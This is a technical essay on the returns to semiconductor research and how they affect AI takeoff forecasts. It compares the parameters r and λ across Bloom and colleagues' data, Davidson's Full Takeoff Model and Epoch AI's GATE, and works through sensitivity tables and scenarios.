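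Better software also benefits the chips already installed, as in GATE, while better hardware raises capacity only as new chips are added. If new chips become twice as good while capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, total capacity after a year is about 70% higher than without the improvement.

The high estimate of r for chips is compatible with the forecasts of fast software progress, because r doesn't determine how soon research effort arrives or how long the results take to reach a data centre.

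### Software progress in 2026

Recent evidence strengthens the timing argument. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did by itself, with only general human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

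Progress also appears to have sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. Chan and colleagues report that this length, called the time horizon, doubled roughly every seven months at first but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent pace continues, AI will be able to complete tasks that take an expert several months by mid-2028.

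If software can improve this quickly, new chips have less time to make a difference. But time horizons don't measure hardware returns. Estimating those would require a record of chip research and the progress it produced. Both larger training runs and better algorithms can lengthen time horizons, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of software. It also doesn't show that progress would continue at this pace if the stock of chips stopped growing.

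Fast progress isn't necessarily self-sustaining either. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computation, research productivity would have to rise about 15% for each point AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic survey suggests that researchers became four times as productive over that period, which they consider very likely too high, but even that would be only about 9% per point. They add that the productivity gain per point is probably rising, so AI could pass the threshold soon.

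### If software needs more chips

Chip research matters more if software progress stalls and takeoff lasts for years. Software research needs computation for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. Even if AI supplied millions of extra researchers, they could still have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

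Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived what a software explosion would require on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on σ (sigma), which measures how easily extra thinking can replace computation in research. With λ and φ now describing software, and φ still meaning how fast progress gets harder, the conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, thinking can replace computation easily, and an explosion requires λ > φ.
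- If σ equals 1, it requires (1 − γ) × λ > φ, where γ is the weight of computation in research.
- If σ is below 1, it requires φ < 0, so each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find.

Davidson and Houlden assume that σ equals 1. The last condition is so strict that, if it held, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how four AI companies divided their budgets between researchers and computation from 2014 to 2024. When they measured computation directly, σ was about 2.6, which means that thinking can easily replace computation. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.1. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra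 experiments.

The second result would seriously undermine software-only forecasts. Suppose the number of experiments limits research completely, and φ for software is 1, close to Chan and colleagues' estimate. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes twice as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the sixth takes 32 months and ends more than five years after the start, which is long enough for several generations of chips. Better chips would relieve the shortage of experiments if developers used them to run more experiments and not only to train larger models.

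Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This argument works if small experiments remain informative. If useful experiments must grow with the largest models, better algorithms make both more efficient by the same factor and the compute shortage remains. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments already predict some results at larger scales, but other results may appear only near frontier scale.

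Past software progress may also have depended on growing computation. Some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs, so developers might have found fewer useful improvements with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make existing estimates of software returns too high for a world with fixed computation. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the computation available for training limits how far better algorithms can raise capabilities. Once capabilities reach that limit, they stop improving until developers get more chips.

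The AI Futures Model gives this reply some support. If better choices of research direction were the only source of improvement, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last at the model's median settings, and successive doublings would get faster in only 38% of the simulations. The growing supply of computation therefore helps to sustain many of the model's takeoffs.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, used judgement to adjust its results for factors it leaves out. Lifland raised the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The main reasons included automated chip research, chip production, wider economic automation and a shift towards research that needs less computation. The adjustment is much larger at three years than at one, which fits the timing argument that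 chip research adds little to a takeoff that lasts months but could speed up one that would otherwise last years.

If chips keep improving by 28% a year in computation per dollar, that improvement accounts for a little under a quarter of the current growth in AI computing capacity. The rest comes mostly from making and buying more chips. That expansion can't continue indefinitely, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the size of the economy may eventually limit it. Developers would then depend much more on better chips.

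## Whether the estimates rest on the same data

Most models that include chip research use a value of about 5 for its returns. All these values depend on the same record of semiconductor research spending, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compiled the record to find out whether research was becoming less productive. Their paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) reports that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

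| Model | r | λ | Research input | Chip progress | Period | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 5 | 1, by assumption | Yearly spending divided by graduates' pay | Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | Company accounts and patent records |
| Full Takeoff Model (*Takeoff speeds report*) | 5.2 | 1 in the fit | Cumulative spending, adjusted for inflation | FLOP per dollar of GPUs | 2006–2022 | Bloom and colleagues' spending data, Epoch AI's GPU data |
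| *GATE*, published appendix | 1.82 | 0.14 | Same as Davidson | Same as Davidson | 2006–2022 | Davidson's 5.2, a λ from a chess engine and a discount for spending |
| GATE, online documentation | 5.2 | 0.14 | Same as Davidson | Same as Davidson | 2006–2022 | Davidson's 5.2 |
| Network model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | 5 | 1 | Same as Bloom | Same as Bloom | 1971–2014 | Bloom and colleagues' φ of 0.2 |
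| Forethought's research note | 4 or less, adjusted from 5 | No separate value | Same as Davidson | Same as Davidson | 2006–2022 | Davidson's 5.2, rounded |

Only two of the six rows, Bloom and colleagues' and Davidson's, compare research with chip progress directly. The other four copy or adjust one of those results. Because Davidson also used Bloom and colleagues' spending data, an error in those data would affect the whole table. If chip research grew one and a half times as fast as those data indicate, every r would fall by a third.

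The figures 5 and 5.2 are close partly by coincidence, because they cover different years. For 1970 to 2008, most of the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, Davidson's method gives 7.1. The two methods therefore differ by about 40% for roughly the same decades.

### What Bloom and colleagues counted

The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* explains how Bloom and colleagues built the series. They began with the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from around the world. They included early companies that have since disappeared, such as Fairchild. Without these companies, research would seem to have started from almost nothing, because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971.

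Many of these companies also did research unrelated to chips. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to separate it out, both using the share of each company's patents in the semiconductor patent class. A "narrow" measure multiplies every company's research budget by this share. A "broad" measure counts all the research at specialists such as Intel and applies the share only to conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba.

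The choice makes a large difference for Intel, whose share of patents in the semiconductor class fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The narrow measure therefore leaves out almost all of Intel's recent research.

Bloom and colleagues then converted each year's spending into a number of "effective researchers" by dividing it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If that income is $50,000, a budget of $1 billion counts as 20,000 effective researchers. This isn't a headcount, because part of the money pays for equipment and materials. They chose the conversion to test a theory in which a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate. In their main series, the number of effective researchers grew 6.8% a year, or 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

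Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout the period, rather than measuring progress year by year. This is continuous growth of 35% a year. Dividing the growth of research by the growth of chips gives the φ of about 0.2 that underlies the r of 5. Because chip growth is assumed to be constant, these data can't show a fall in returns caused by a slowdown in Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues mention the debate about such a slowdown and point out that a slowdown would only strengthen their conclusion that research productivity has fallen.

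### What Davidson changed

Davidson adjusted the spending figures for inflation instead of converting them into numbers of researchers. Davidson used the narrow measure, with equipment makers included, and extended it beyond 2015 by assuming that spending kept growing at its recent pace. The spending figures for about seven of the sixteen years behind the 5.2 estimate are therefore extrapolated.

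Davidson never divided spending by wages, so the estimate of 5.2 is a return on money, and GATE's discount for higher salaries counts the same loss twice.

Davidson also combined a narrow measure of research with a broad measure of progress. The semiconductor patent class mostly covers devices and how to make them, so it suits a study of transistor counts. FLOP per dollar also improves when designers find better ways to arrange a processor's calculations, and patents on that work largely fall into other classes. The research measure therefore omits much of the design research that raises FLOP per dollar, which makes r too high.

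Bloom and colleagues' alternative measures give a rough idea of the size of this error. Effective researchers grew 4.8% a year under the narrow measure, compared with 6.8% in the main series and 7.6% in one version of the broad measure. If the gaps were similar between 2006 and 2022, cumulative research input grew 7.4% to 8.2% a year instead of 5.4%, and r for GPUs was between 3.4 and 3.8. This correction is uncertain because the gaps are averages over 43 years, but it would affect every value based on Davidson's 5.2.

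Chip measurements also contain errors, which matter most over short periods. Davidson's estimate of 4.3 for 2008 to 2018 depends on two readings of FLOP per dollar. If either is wrong by a factor of two, r could be anywhere from 3.0 to 5.5. The same error would change the estimate for 1970 to 2008 by only about 0.2.

### Changing one measurement at a time

The table uses Bloom and colleagues' main series as its baseline. Each row below the baseline changes one choice and divides the growth of chips by the growth of research. The growth rate for FLOP per dollar is Davidson's for 1970 to 2018.

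| Choice | Growth of chips | Growth of research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: transistors per chip and effective researchers | 35% | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| FLOP per dollar instead of transistors per chip | 53% | 6.8% | 7.8 |
| Cost per transistor, halving every three years | 23% | 6.8% | 3.4 |
| Real dollars instead of researchers, if pay rose 1% a year faster than prices | 35% | 7.8% | 4.5 |
| Researchers' pay growing 1% a year faster than assumed | 35% | 5.8% | 6.0 |
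| Narrow measure of research | 35% | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Broad measure, with less weight on conglomerates | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel's research alone | 35% | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The highest value is three times the lowest, though the row for Intel isn't a serious candidate because Intel was tiny in 1971, so its budget grew much faster than the industry's. Erdil and colleagues describe this as a general problem with young fields, where a narrow definition of research can make effort appear to grow far faster than a broad one does. They also note that critics thought Bloom and colleagues' results depended too much on which research they counted, especially for Moore's law.

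#### Transistors, prices and performance

A transistor count doesn't include costs, but *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) explains how the two are related. Each new generation of manufacturing technology made the smallest features about 30% narrower, which halved the area a transistor needed. The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, the discs on which they make chips. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by roughly half with each generation.

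Generations arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, and then about every two. Halving the cost every two years gives the same 35% a year as Bloom and colleagues' transistor count. But figures that Intel published in 2015 show that the area per transistor shrank by about 38% per generation, not 50%, or 24% a year on a two-year cycle. That would put r at 3.5 even if the cost of processing silicon hadn't risen, but it did rise, because the next increase in wafer size, which Intel had expected around 2012, never came. The two-year cycle ended in 2014, and Intel's next generation was due about four years later.

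These costs leave out improvements in quality. Smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power, so the price of a given amount of performance fell faster than the cost of a transistor. This helps explain why FLOP per dollar grew much faster than either transistor measure. Flamm found that processor performance improved very rapidly in the late 1990s, but that improvement slowed dramatically after 2000. This supports Davidson's finding that growth in FLOP per dollar slowed, with evidence that doesn't come from the same price data.

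Economists can also measure the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity, which is its output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials it uses. Using this measure, Bloom and colleagues found a φ of about 0.3, which implies an r of about 3.3. FLOP per dollar is still the most relevant measure for a takeoff model, but it has to be paired with an equally broad measure of research.

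#### Researchers or dollars

Whether to count researchers or dollars depends on the question. The return on dollars is useful if a government plans to triple research budgets, while the return on labour is more relevant if AI systems are about to join the workforce. The return on labour is higher when researchers' pay rises faster than prices. In the table, pay rising one percentage point a year faster than prices accounts for the gap between an r of 5.1 for labour and 4.5 for money.

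Both methods handle equipment badly. Dividing a budget by wages counts money spent on a microscope as if it had hired a person. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) studied American research between 1968 and 2019 and found that equipment and researchers complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. Extra researchers can therefore only partly make up for a lack of equipment. They argue that research has been short of equipment and that ideas haven't become harder to find.

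Computers are a particular problem because chip researchers use the products they improve. Flamm describes a self-reinforcing process in which cheaper computers made it cheaper to model and engineer the next chips. Adjusting research spending for general inflation misses most of this gain. If computers take 5% of research budgets (an illustrative figure) and a dollar buys 28% more computation each year, research input grows about 1.4 percentage points faster than Davidson's figure, and r for GPUs falls from 5.2 to 4.1. The effect would be somewhat smaller if extra computers are a poor substitute for people. A takeoff model that uses 5.2 and also adds the benefit of cheaper computation for AI researchers counts part of the same feedback loop twice.

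#### Suppliers, universities and materials science

Semiconductor Digest notes that the usual industry totals cover chip designers and manufacturers but not equipment and materials suppliers, universities or government laboratories. Bloom and colleagues calculated their results both with and without equipment makers. They argue that an equipment maker's research belongs to a separate industry if the price of its machines reflects their full value to chip manufacturers. Otherwise, chip manufacturers get some of the benefit for free, and the research should count.

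Leaving out a group of researchers changes r only if their number grows at a different rate. If universities always did a third as much chip research as companies, including them would raise the total by a third but wouldn't affect its growth rate. If instead half the relevant research took place outside the industry and grew 4% a year, compared with 6.8% inside it, the total would grow about 5.4% a year, and r would rise from 5.1 to 6.5. A wider definition therefore lowers r if the additional work grew faster than the industry's own, as design research probably did, and raises it if that work grew more slowly, as university research in an old field might have done.

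### Why growth rates don't reveal λ

Data from a period of steady growth can identify only the ratio λ/φ. If research grows 7% a year and chips improve 35% a year, GATE's λ of 0.14 fits as well as a λ of 1, as long as φ is a fifth of λ in both cases. The two values of λ lead to different predictions only when research departs from its trend.

The ups and downs in real data, which could in principle show which λ is right, help little when research and technology both follow smooth trends. Erdil and colleagues calculated that if the correlation between the logarithms of research and technology is ρ, the effective number of observations for estimating λ and φ separately is multiplied by 1 − ρ². For research and productivity in the whole American economy, ρ is about 0.974, so 67 years of data amount to only about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues couldn't even rule out a λ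 of zero.

The chip data behind the value of 5 are even less informative, because Bloom and colleagues' measure of progress stays at a constant 35% a year. That would also fit a world in which λ and φ are both zero and chips improve at the same pace regardless of spending. The data can't rule this out, but engineers can trace new chips to the research that produced them, which is a reason to reject it. Davidson's data are slightly more informative because progress and research growth both slowed after 2008, but a single slowdown isn't enough to estimate λ and φ separately.

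Bloom and colleagues gave several reasons for assuming that λ = 1. Spending already gives less weight to less talented researchers, because they earn less. There was also no consensus on a better value, and a different one wouldn't have changed their conclusion that research productivity was falling. They also expected λ to be lower in the short run than in the long run, because doubling research within a year would cause a lot of duplication, while a gradual increase gives researchers time to spread out. A takeoff would increase research suddenly, so their λ of 1 is a poor guide to its first years.

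Epoch AI avoided this problem in GATE by taking λ from research on Stockfish, the chess engine. Stockfish's data are much better suited to estimating λ, because research effort fluctuated and developers measured the effect of each improvement. Erdil and colleagues estimated a λ of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, but they measured effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform that developers use to check proposed changes. *GATE* describes the result as a λ for human labour, although twice as many tests doesn't necessarily mean twice as many people or twice as much thought. Applying it to chip spending therefore assumes that tests are a good measure of labour, that labour is a good measure of spending, and that λ is the same for chess software and semiconductors.

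The Stockfish estimate of λ could be too high or too low for chips. Stockfish developers can see one another's work because the project is open, whereas chip companies keep secrets and probably duplicate more, which would make λ lower for chips. But extra tests on a chess engine may go to increasingly trivial changes, while chip researchers can divide a large problem among many specialised fields, which would make λ higher for chips. Even for Stockfish, the estimate might not measure cause and effect. Erdil and colleagues warn that developers may put in more effort when progress looks promising, which could make research seem more or less productive than it is.

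Stockfish also shows that a simple ratio of growth rates can be far off. Its efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, but Erdil and colleagues got only 0.83 when they fitted the full growth law. They class Davidson's calculation as the same method, though it is more accurate because it uses cumulative research, and it is exact if λ = 1 and chips started from almost nothing. Correcting an error as large as Stockfish's would reduce 5.2 to about 1.8, but there's no particular reason to expect one. The Stockfish data cover only 11 years and include a sudden jump in 2020, when developers added a neural network.

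If only λ is wrong, the error in r is smaller. Suppose research spending grew 7% a year until 2000 and 4% afterwards, which roughly reproduces Davidson's figure of 5.4% for growth in cumulative input from 2006 to 2022. Fitting the growth law with λ = 0.4 then gives an r of 4.6 instead of 5.2.

### Evidence since 2022

None of the values of r in the first table uses data on chips released after 2022. *GATE* came out in 2025 and starts with H growing 27.5% a year, almost the same as Davidson's 28% for the earlier period. Its company research budgets are from 2022 and include, besides Intel's, $5.5 billion at TSMC, $5.3 billion at Nvidia, $5 billion at AMD and $3.4 billion at ASML. Davidson put Nvidia's budget at about $4 billion for 2021, so the budget was growing quickly even before the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

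These budgets suggest that research behind AI chips has sped up. Combined with the growth rates Davidson reported for Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, they imply that the three companies' total research spending grew about 12% a year from 2016 to 2021. If all relevant research spending grew at that rate after decades of growth at 5.4%, cumulative input would have grown about 6.3% a year over those five years, because it responds slowly to changes in spending. If GPUs kept improving by 28% a year, r would then have been about 4.4. The company figures therefore point to a value somewhat below 5.2, though well above GATE's 1.82.

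Later data could provide a better test. If research spending has continued to grow 12% a year, the cumulative total has grown nearly 8% a year since 2021. At that rate, an r of 5.2 implies that FLOP per dollar has doubled about every 20 months. If it has instead kept doubling every two and a half years, r has been about 3.6.

Using GPU prices would make this test misleading. When buyers want more chips than manufacturers can make, sellers can charge far more than production costs, and FLOP per dollar rises more slowly than the technology improves. If the cost of producing a given amount of computation fell at the old pace for four years while the ratio of price to cost doubled, FLOP per dollar would grow only about 11% a year. Dividing that by research growth of 5.4% would give an r of 2, when the true value was still 5.2.

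Uncertainty about a single price can also distort a short series. *GATE* puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in one place and $40,000 in another. Over four years, that difference changes the growth of FLOP per dollar by about seven percentage points a year, and r by about 1.3. Davidson's model leaves out the possibility that a rush for AI chips would raise their prices. Production costs would give a better estimate of r, but a forecast of how much computation developers can afford also has to include the prices they pay during a shortage.

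## How much predicted takeoff speed depends on hardware returns

Within the range that Davidson thought plausible, r makes little difference to takeoff speed. Raising r from 4.3 to 7.1 adds about 0.4 orders of magnitude of computation per dollar over five years, while Davidson's best-guess takeoff has to cover four orders of magnitude. Errors in the chip data therefore affect these forecasts less than one might expect. λ matters much more, because AI could suddenly increase research effort, and λ determines how strongly chip progress responds. However, the chip data provide almost no information about λ.

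### Published tests of the Full Takeoff Model

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson's 2023 forecast comes from 10,000 simulations. For nearly every parameter, each simulation drew a value between a conservative and an aggressive estimate, with equal chances of landing above or below the best guess. Davidson also linked some parameters, so a simulation with fast growth in software spending usually had fast growth in chip research spending too.

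The table gives takeoff speed in years. The third column uses a lower estimate of the computation needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, with a median of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The last column shows Davidson's personal estimates.

| Percentile | Main simulations | Lower training requirements | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
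| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

Davidson's own range is wider than the simulated one because a sudden jump in AI capabilities could make takeoff very short, and delays in putting AI to work could make it long. The simulated figures include only runs that reach full automation by 2100, which make up 89% of the main set according to *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page on the model's website. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years instead of 2.9, presumably from a different set of runs.

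The simulations only drew values between the conservative and aggressive estimates, which for r are about 4.3 and 7.1, so they didn't test values nearly as low as GATE's published 1.82. The range from 0.8 to 12.5 years mostly reflects uncertainty about things other than r.

A separate test changed one parameter at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value and held the rest fixed. The summary lists the seven parameters that affected takeoff speed most, in order:

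1. the computation needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. λ, the response of progress to more research in the same year
4. returns to software research
5. how much easier it is to automate AI research than other work
6. how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research
7. how far AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer

Hardware returns aren't on the list, partly because Davidson's range for r is narrow. His highest value is only 1.65 times the lowest, whereas the effective FLOP gap could be anything from one to eight orders of magnitude. A parameter can rank low in a test like this because it has little effect or because the modeler was confident about its value, and both seem true of r. The summary doesn't report a takeoff length for each value of r.

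Much of the effect behind λ's high rank may come from software research rather than hardware, because the Full Takeoff Model applies the same λ to both. Davidson's r excludes λ, so if the test lowered λ without raising r to fit the historical data again, it also lowered the long-run return, λ/φ, in both fields.

Epoch AI, which ran the test, calls it "superficial". One problem, explained by the reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, is that changing a parameter while the others stay at their defaults can be misleading if its effect would be different at other settings. The reviewer suggested averaging the effect over many settings, testing parameters in pairs, and calculating how strongly each one correlates with takeoff speed across all the simulations. Testing in pairs would be especially useful for r and λ, because the effect of each depends on the other.

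*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds*, written by someone outside the project and posted on the forum LessWrong, tested λ separately. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 at Davidson's best-guess settings delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. A reader who repeated the change found a delay of two years with aggressive settings and three years with the reader's own preferred settings. Even a sevenfold cut in λ thus moved the date by only a few years. These figures again include software, and they are for the date of full automation, not the length of takeoff.

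### How much AI automation contributes

The *Takeoff speeds report* compares takeoff with and without the contribution of AI to research and production:

| Scenario | With AI automation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 years | 16.5 years |
| Medium timelines, best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years |
| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 years | 63.6 years |
| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
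| Medium timelines, conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years |

In the medium best-guess scenario, automation saves nine years. This is the combined effect of better software, better chips and a larger economy, so the chip loop accounts for only part of it.

The chip loop also starts late. In Open Philanthropy's summary, the median doubling time for FLOP per dollar is 3.1 years when full automation is ten years away, 2.7 years at five years away, 1.2 years at two, and 0.3 years at one. In a three-year takeoff, chips therefore improve at close to their old pace at first and speed up dramatically only near the end. A higher r makes that final acceleration steeper, but little of the gap remains by then.

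### GATE and the network model

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a test of how GATE's results change with hardware returns alone. *GATE* presents the model as a tool for trying out different assumptions, and users can change research returns, the limit on hardware efficiency and the requirements for full automation. The published appendix implies an r of 1.82 and the online documentation implies 5.2, so comparing GATE's results under the two values would be valuable.

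Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also tested their network model by changing which sectors AI works in, but they apparently kept the return to chip research at 5. The effect of other returns can be calculated from their condition for explosive growth. If AI does the same share of tasks in all four sectors, the share needed for explosive growth is 1/(2.53 + r), where r is the return to chip research and 2.53 comes from the other three sectors. That share is 23% for an r of 1.82, 15% for 4.3, 13% for 5 and 10% for 7.1.

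These thresholds don't translate into years, but the equations that all these models share can show how r and λ affect the speed of chip progress. Three simple cases cover the main ways research effort could grow: people gradually expand it, spending jumps, or AI takes over the research.

### Case 1: people gradually expand chip research

Suppose yearly research input has grown 5% a year for a long time and then starts to grow 17% a year, as in Davidson's "wake-up". AI does none of the research. With λ = 1, hardware efficiency depends on cumulative research input, and at the start the total equals 20 years of spending at the current level. After t years, it is:

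total = 20 + (e^(0.17t) − 1) / 0.17

After five years, the second term is 7.9, so total cumulative input has risen from 20 to 27.9, a factor of 1.39 or 0.144 orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude of cumulative input raises FLOP per dollar by r orders of magnitude, so chips gain 0.62 orders of magnitude if r is 4.3, 0.75 if r is 5.2 and 1.02 if r is 7.1.

The lowest and highest of these differ by 0.4 orders of magnitude, a tenth of Davidson's best-guess gap. A takeoff that covers four orders of magnitude in five years averages 0.8 a year, so a difference of 0.4 amounts to about half a year. The two published medians for the same model, 2.9 and 3.6 years, differ by more than that.

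The gains are small because the accumulated total lags. Its growth rate is 8.4% after five years, 11.8% after ten and 15.7% after twenty. With an r of 5.2, FLOP per dollar grows 26% a year at the start and 44% a year after five years, which is only half of Davidson's long-run figure of 88%.

Most of the 0.4 difference arises because a higher r, combined with the same 5% annual growth in research input, implies that chips are already improving faster today. If input had continued to grow at 5% a year, the three values of r would have given 0.47, 0.56 and 0.77 orders of magnitude. The surge in research spending adds only 0.15, 0.19 and 0.25.

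But the current pace of chip progress is something that people can observe. A modeler who is unsure about r can still require the model to start at the right speed, as Epoch AI did when it chose GATE's scaling constant. In the cumulative form of the law, the growth rate of H is r times yearly input divided by the total. If H is growing 27.5% a year, the total must therefore equal r/0.275 years of current spending. This comes to 15.6 years for an r of 4.3, 18.9 for 5.2 and 25.8 for 7.1. A higher r then goes with a larger accumulated total, which is harder to expand, and the two effects almost cancel out:

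| r | Research growth stays at 5% | Research growth jumps to 17% | Same jump, with H starting at 27.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 5.2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 7.1 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

*Gain in FLOP per dollar after five years, in orders of magnitude.*

In the last column, varying r across its whole range makes a difference of 0.06 orders of magnitude, or about a month of takeoff. GATE's published values of λ and φ would give 0.60, almost exactly what chips would gain by continuing at 27.5% a year. The surge in spending just about offsets the increasing difficulty of progress. Even with GATE's values, takeoff would take only about three months longer than with an r of 5.2 and a λ of 1.

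These results apply to a gradual increase over a few years. Over longer periods, growth in H approaches r times the growth of research input, and the differences become large.

### Case 2: spending rises tenfold at once

Suppose spending on chip research jumps to ten times its old level and stays there. In GATE's law of motion, the growth rate of H immediately rises by a factor of 10^λ. Chips then improve 1.38 times as fast with GATE's λ of 0.14, compared with ten times as fast if λ were 1. The value of r does not affect this initial increase.

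It begins to matter as H rises and progress gets harder. If H starts at 1 and was growing 27.5% a year before the jump, then after t years:

H^φ = 1 + φ × 0.275 × 10^λ × t

The table applies this formula to several combinations, without a physical ceiling. Gains are again in orders of magnitude.

| λ | r | First response | Gain after one year | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 10 times | 0.92 | 2.7 |
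| 1 | 5.2 | 10 times | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 10 times | 1.01 | 3.3 |
| ⅔ | 5.2 | 4.6 times | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 2.5 times | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| 0.14 | 5.2 | 1.38 times | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.14 | 1.82 | 1.38 times | 0.16 | 0.77 |

With λ = 1, varying r across Davidson's range changes the five-year gain by 0.6 orders of magnitude. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.14 with r fixed at 5.2 reduces the gain by 2.1 orders of magnitude, more than half of Davidson's best-guess gap. At the bottom of the table, nearly tripling r adds only 0.03. With GATE's λ, the choice between GATE's two values of r therefore has almost no effect on the first five years.

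A λ of 1 is hard to believe for a jump this large, because it would mean the industry could spend ten times as much on research overnight and use every dollar as well as before. Davidson considered a quick one-time increase of more than twofold plausible, but wasn't sure the research sector could use that much money productively.

The same calculation applies when the additional effort comes from AI, though AI might have a different λ. The LessWrong review argues for a low λ because when a technology is very lucrative or matters to national security, many companies and governments pursue it at the same time, often in secret, and a boom attracts investors who can't tell good projects from bad ones. A commenter replied that many other fields have the same problems, so the historical data should already reflect them.

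One reader also argued in the comments that λ could be higher for AI. If AI writes the code, and that is half the work of a research project, the same researchers can work up to twice as fast without having to coordinate with anyone new. Another reader pointed out that copies of an AI system can share what they learn almost at once, so many copies might work more like one very fast researcher than like thousands of separate people. This argument is reasonable for work that AI can do entirely by thinking, but weaker for chip research, where the copies would still have to wait for the same experiments. Davidson's model already includes part of the effect because it accounts for AI researchers thinking faster.

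### Case 3: AI does all the research

In the last case, AI does all chip research and effort rises in proportion to H. If H starts at 1 and grows 27.5% a year at first, its growth rate is:

growth rate of H = 0.275 × H^(λ−φ)

To find out how long H takes to become infinite when λ is greater than φ, let x stand for H^(−(λ−φ)). As H rises from 1 towards infinity, x falls from 1 to 0, and under this law it falls at a constant rate of (λ − φ) × 0.275 per year. It therefore reaches zero, and H becomes infinite, after:

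years = 1 / ((λ − φ) × 0.275)

With λ = 1, this gives 4.7 years for r = 4.3, 4.5 years for r = 5.2 and 4.2 years for r = 7.1. With λ = 0.4 and r = 5.2, it gives 11 years. GATE's published values (λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.0769) give 58 years, but this isn't a prediction of GATE itself, because its research equation has no AI researchers.

The reason r matters so little becomes clear if φ is replaced by λ/r:

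years = 1 / (λ × (1 − 1/r) × 0.275)

When r is well above 1, the term 1 − 1/r is close to its maximum of 1, at 0.77 for an r of 4.3 and 0.86 for an r of 7.1. With λ = 1, even an infinite r would shorten the time only to 3.6 years. There is no such limit for λ, and halving it always doubles the time. At an r of 5.2, raising λ by 10% shortens the time by about 9%, but raising r by 10% shortens it by only 2%.

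The order reverses near the self-acceleration threshold. The two parameters have roughly equal effects when r is 2, and r matters more below that. With λ = 1, H becomes infinite after 8 years if r is 1.82, 22 years if r is 1.2 and 76 years if r is 1.05. If r is 1 or below, H never becomes infinite. Hardware returns therefore matter little if r is anywhere near 5 and a great deal if it is close to 1, so the published ranking doesn't show that they are unimportant in general.

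A starting rate of 27.5% a year is also conservative, because replacing people with AI would probably increase research effort immediately. If effort jumps tenfold at the start, the time is divided by 10^λ, as in case 2. With an r of 5.2, it falls from 4.5 years to less than six months if λ is 1, and from 11 years to 4.5 if λ is 0.4. With GATE's values, it falls only from 58 years to 42. A high λ strengthens both the response to the jump and the acceleration that follows.

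### What ceilings, equipment and delays change

The date at which H becomes infinite is useful for comparing parameters, but no real chip will reach infinite H, and the date exaggerates the difference between fast and slow cases. A more practical measure is the time chips take to become 300 times as cost-effective, which is 21 years at a steady growth rate of 27.5% a year. The last column below adds GATE's ceiling, which steadily slows growth until it stops after five orders of magnitude.

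| λ | r | Years until H is infinite | Years to a 300-fold gain | The same, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
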